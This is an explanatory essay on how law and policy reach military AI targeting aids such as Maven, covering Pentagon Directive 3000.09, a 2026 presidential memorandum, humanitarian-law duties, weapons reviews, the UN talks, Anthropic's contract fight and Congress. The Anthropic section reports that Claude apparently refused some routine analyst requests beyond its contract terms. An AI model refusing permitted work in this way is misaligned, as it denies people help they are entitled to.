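Removing the human approver can be right for a ship's defences, as long as people decide beforehand when and where to switch them on and know what else will be in the sky. For strikes that can wait, removing the approver would mean giving up a safeguard that adds little burden, only because an army has run it badly.

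The safeguard needs more than a longer countdown to work. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described a Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people can't stay alert for long while watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that it is unreasonable to demand this of them. He recommends training crews on difficult cases until they learn when to trust the system, and keeping them in the job long enough to become good at it. An army can give a targeting officer, unlike a Patriot crew, something to do besides watch. It can require her to find out for herself what a building is before anyone may strike it, and people are much better at investigating than at waiting for an alarm.

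## Which rules reach decision aids

An army can order its officers to find out what a building is before they approve a strike on it, but few outside rules would require it to give that order. Since about 2012, governments and campaigners have concentrated on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, because these were more alarming and seemed to be where the law had a gap. Programs that only advise appeared to need no separate law, since the laws of war already bind the person who approves each strike.

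Decision aids are also hard to define. Inspectors can test a missile, but a rule covering every program whose output informs a strike would apply to weather forecasting software and a spreadsheet of targets in Excel as well as to Maven. Legislators have mostly avoided the problem. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, exempts all systems used exclusively for military purposes, whether or not they fire weapons.

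### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that appears nowhere in the text. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same points about the earlier version. An officer who switches on a ship's guns and lets them select among incoming missiles may well be exercising an appropriate level of judgment.

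The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates. That is reasonable, since a crew with 13 seconds to stop a missile can't weigh a decision as fully as a staff with a week. But a standard this flexible is very hard to breach. If a commander allows 20 seconds per target and calls that appropriate, an inspector couldn't use the text to prove otherwise.

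Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon keeps its attacks within the time and area the commander intended and that, if it can't, it stops or asks the operator for input. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the review. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to limit these waivers, and points out that the Pentagon's directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

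Whether the directive covers software that only recommends targets depends on what counts as a weapon system. Semi-autonomous weapons may include such software, so a missile launcher that suggests targets to its operator is covered. But the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need to be self-sufficient. An artillery battery can fire without Maven, so Maven is probably not part of the battery's weapon system. This is less clear if the battery gets all its fire orders from Maven. It is also unclear, according to Just Security, where AI that proposes courses of action would fall.

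| Requirement in the directive | Autonomous weapon | Semi-autonomous weapon | Decision aid that is not part of a weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing against an enemy who adapts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Display that trained operators readily understand | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data sources that staff can audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal review | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approval by senior officials | Yes, unless exempt or waived | No | No |

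Other Pentagon rules may still require some of these steps for a decision aid. If the Pentagon reclassified Maven as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, senior officials still wouldn't have to approve it, but the requirements for testing and auditable data sources would apply. Those requirements matter more for a decision aid than senior approval does.

The directive's main aim is to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon hits someone or something nobody meant to target. A missile that met every requirement would still have destroyed the school at Minab, because it would have hit the building on the target list. Only a rule about how staff compile and check the list could have helped.

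### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the 2023 directive and requires a review every year after that. The Pentagon is therefore due to replace the 2023 text, if it hasn't already.

The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A person can do both without approving anything beforehand, so the definition fits a human on the loop at least as well as a human in the loop. WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, can see a future in which AI determines what to hit. He added that people would need confidence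 that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

Another part of the memorandum could matter more for decision aids. It orders a policy on the use of AI in all national security systems, which could include Maven. But the memorandum also rescinds a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and the accompanying guidance, which included risk-management rules for high-impact uses of AI in general. Decision aids may therefore have lost some safeguards, which the new policy could restore.

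Targeting doctrine applies more directly to decision aids because it sets out how staffs choose targets. The version the Pentagon approved in April 2026 acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but, according to NDTV, doesn't supply them. Outsiders can't easily check the rest of it because the newest public edition dates from 2018.

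The Pentagon also has six principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, which cover decision aids as well as weapons. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported on how well people follow them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the review, which surveyed one official from each of ten projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Most teams had taken at least first steps toward following the principles. But four officials said their project's requirements didn't align with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

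Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. There is clearer evidence that the principles are in a weak position. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". The Pentagon division that helps to teach the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February and, according to the report, is unlikely to fill the rest.

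### The commander's duties

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, applies to every attack, whatever software the staff used. Its main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never joined. Both accept the core duties as customary law, though they dispute some details.

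- **Distinction.** Commanders may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. If there is doubt whether a school or a house is serving a military purpose, the protocol requires them to presume that it isn't.
- **Proportionality.** They may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
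- **Precaution.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit harm to civilians, and call the attack off if the target turns out not to be military.

None of these legal duties is defined by a confidence score. If a screen identifies, with 80 per cent confidence, the truck from the earlier examples as a launcher, the officer still has to ask what the other 20 per cent consists of and whether she can reduce it. In the 2003 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, judges at the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal tested proportionality by asking what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. An officer who reads only the software's summary when she could easily open the full record would have trouble meeting that test.

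"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, and software changes what is practicable. A commander with a deadline may be able to argue that checking 1,000 sets of coordinates against a public map by hand wasn't feasible. Once the headquarters has a program that can do it in seconds, the commander can no longer use that argument. A decision aid can therefore raise the legal standard as well as help people meet it.

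The duties bind people who plan or decide on attacks, which may not include an engineer who set a threshold a year earlier. They are also enforced mostly after a strike, when an investigator needs records that the army holds. Criminal liability usually requires intent or something close to it, so a commander who honestly believed a false database entry will rarely face trial, although the state may still be responsible for the breach.

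Dorsey and Bo examine how the duty of precaution works at each stage of the targeting cycle. They argue that decision aids are seen as harmless because people assume they merely assist a human decision, when in practice they influence it.

### Whether a decision aid is a "means or method of warfare"

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine, before anyone uses it, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Whether this duty covers a program like Lavender depends on how one interprets that phrase.

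On the narrow reading, a means of warfare is a weapon or the equipment that delivers force. A program that ranks targets delivers no force, so it needs no review. American practice is close to this view. The United States isn't bound by Article 36 but reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and the directive requires legal reviews only for weapon systems. A US Air Force instruction from 2011 defined weapons as devices designed to kill, injure or disable people or to destroy or damage property, which would not cover a list of names. The narrow reading is also more practical, because a rule that covered everything that helps an attack would require lawyers to review radios and binoculars.

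The broad reading relies on the word "method". An army that attacks people because their score exceeds a threshold has arguably adopted a new method of fighting, even if the bombs are old. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews partly supports this reading, since it extends the review to how doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement prescribe a weapon's use. But the guide was written for reviews of weapons, long before the current decision aids, and doesn't settle whether a targeting program needs its own review.

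Dorsey and Bo's argument for looking beyond autonomous weapons strengthens the broad reading, whether or not one bases it on Article 36. A tool that identifies, selects and nominates targets can affect who dies far more than a new bomb fuse would, even though the fuse gets a review. The comparison with binoculars is also less convincing for such a tool, because binoculars don't nominate targets.

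Winning this dispute would have limited effect, because each state reviews its own equipment and few publish the results. The lawfulness of a decision aid also depends almost entirely on how people use it. An army can use the same ranked list as the starting point for a day of investigation or as a substitute for it. A useful review would therefore have to approve the software together with a procedure for using it, including a measured error rate and the checks that must follow a nomination. If a unit later lowered the threshold or connected a language model, the approval would lapse. Software that changes every few months would need almost continuous review.

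States can also carry out such reviews without agreeing on terminology. In 2023, the United States launched a declaration on responsible military AI that covers decision support as well as weapons. It recommends steps "such as legal reviews" to keep the technology within international law. It isn't binding, and each government chooses the steps.

### The UN talks

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose five protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. States have discussed a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, for 13 years. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's expert group adopted its final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report sets out elements for an instrument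 but leaves the instrument's legal form open.

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The convention's members met from 16 to 20 November and talked through the following night, but did not agree on a mandate. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian and the Associated Press, reports that more than 100 states wanted a treaty. Russia obstructed the talks, and the United States did not support binding rules. Because the convention works by consensus, a few objections were enough to prevent agreement. The members agreed to keep working on a possible instrument until 2028, but did not commit to making it binding.

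Even a strong protocol would probably leave out most decision aids. Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". Gospel and Lavender only suggest targets, and Prompt Media warns against confusing them with weapons that can decide on and carry out attacks. But a protocol could reach some decision aids indirectly, depending on how it defined human input. If approving a target with a click after 20 seconds didn't count as human input, a targeting program and the missiles fired at the targets on its list could together count as an autonomous weapon. States that use decision aids heavily have a reason to resist such a definition.

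The UN General Assembly has a separate track on military AI. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, which affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. The resolution also asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views on military AI, specifically in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Decision aids are one such area. A follow-up resolution a year later provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Neither the Assembly's resolutions, which are recommendations, nor the informal exchanges can create obligations. The UN process that could lead to binding rules concerns autonomous weapons.

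### Anthropic's contract

Anthropic tried to set a limit by contract instead. Maven used its language model, Claude, under terms that barred using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. An analyst who asked Claude to summarise reports or draft courses of action for an officer broke neither term. The contract allowed Claude to advise on a strike but not to carry one out without a human. Neither term covered how carefully Maven's users had to check Claude's output.

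Early in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to give up its two restrictions, arguing that current models aren't reliable enough to select and engage targets without people. Defense Secretary Hegseth insisted on every use the Pentagon considered lawful, because commanders couldn't be certain that a model with built-in restrictions would do a lawful task when they needed it.

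That worry was partly about decision aids. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on a conservative opinion site, reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepts describing violence. Intelligence analysts routinely do this kind of work. If the description is right, some of the trouble came from Claude declining to help people think, which neither of the two contract terms required.

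In February, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and in early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Contractors must now certify that they don't use its models in military work, as Thubron explains in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. The label is more commonly associated with foreign adversaries, and Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive it.

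The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts, which reached different results. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled in August that the designation under the first statute was unlawful. That statute defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that may sabotage or subvert government systems. The second statute covers any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute on 25 September by two votes to one.

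ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, who found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude to prevent it from doing authorised work. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the legal question depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

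The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in military work, but other federal agencies may still use it. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The court decided a question of procurement law, so its ruling doesn't establish whether an autonomous weapon that runs on a language model would be safe or lawful.

A contract can set a clear limit long before governments agree on one, but it binds only one supplier, and the customer can replace that supplier. Trump's June memorandum makes such limits harder to keep. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses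 their products. The memorandum is a little narrower than that, since it requires a pattern of conduct and allows exceptions of up to a year.

The Pentagon can fairly object to a private company deciding what an elected government may do with its weapons. But a rule of "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law. The law requires very little before a decision aid goes into service, and replacing Claude with a more compliant model would not change those requirements.

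### Congress

Witnesses at the congressional hearing of 16 September 2026, which Oliverio covered, questioned approval buttons. Their concern applies directly to decision aids, but lawmakers have tended to legislate about weapons. Section 130g, a provision catalogued by the Emerging Technology Observatory, gives the defense secretary 30 days to notify Congress of any waiver under Directive 3000.09, with the reasons and expected duration. Maven needs no waiver, and so would lead to no notices, as long as the Pentagon doesn't treat it as an autonomous weapon. The Arms Control Association also reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the panel's approval doesn't make them law.

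CSIS would close the gap by treating the whole software kill chain as a weapon system. Congress could also regulate any program that nominates a particular person or place for attack. The program's error rate would have to be measured before use, and its operators would have to record how many nominations they rejected and why. Such a law would cover Maven's target recommendations but not weather forecasts. It would also cover a spreadsheet that ranks targets by formula, as it should, because a commander can trust a bad spreadsheet as easily as a bad model.

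If publishing error rates might help an enemy, the Pentagon could give them privately to the armed services committees, which already receive classified reports. Measuring the rates is a harder problem, because someone has to establish what each target really was, and after many strikes nobody investigates. Congress could start by funding those investigations through Maven's budget.
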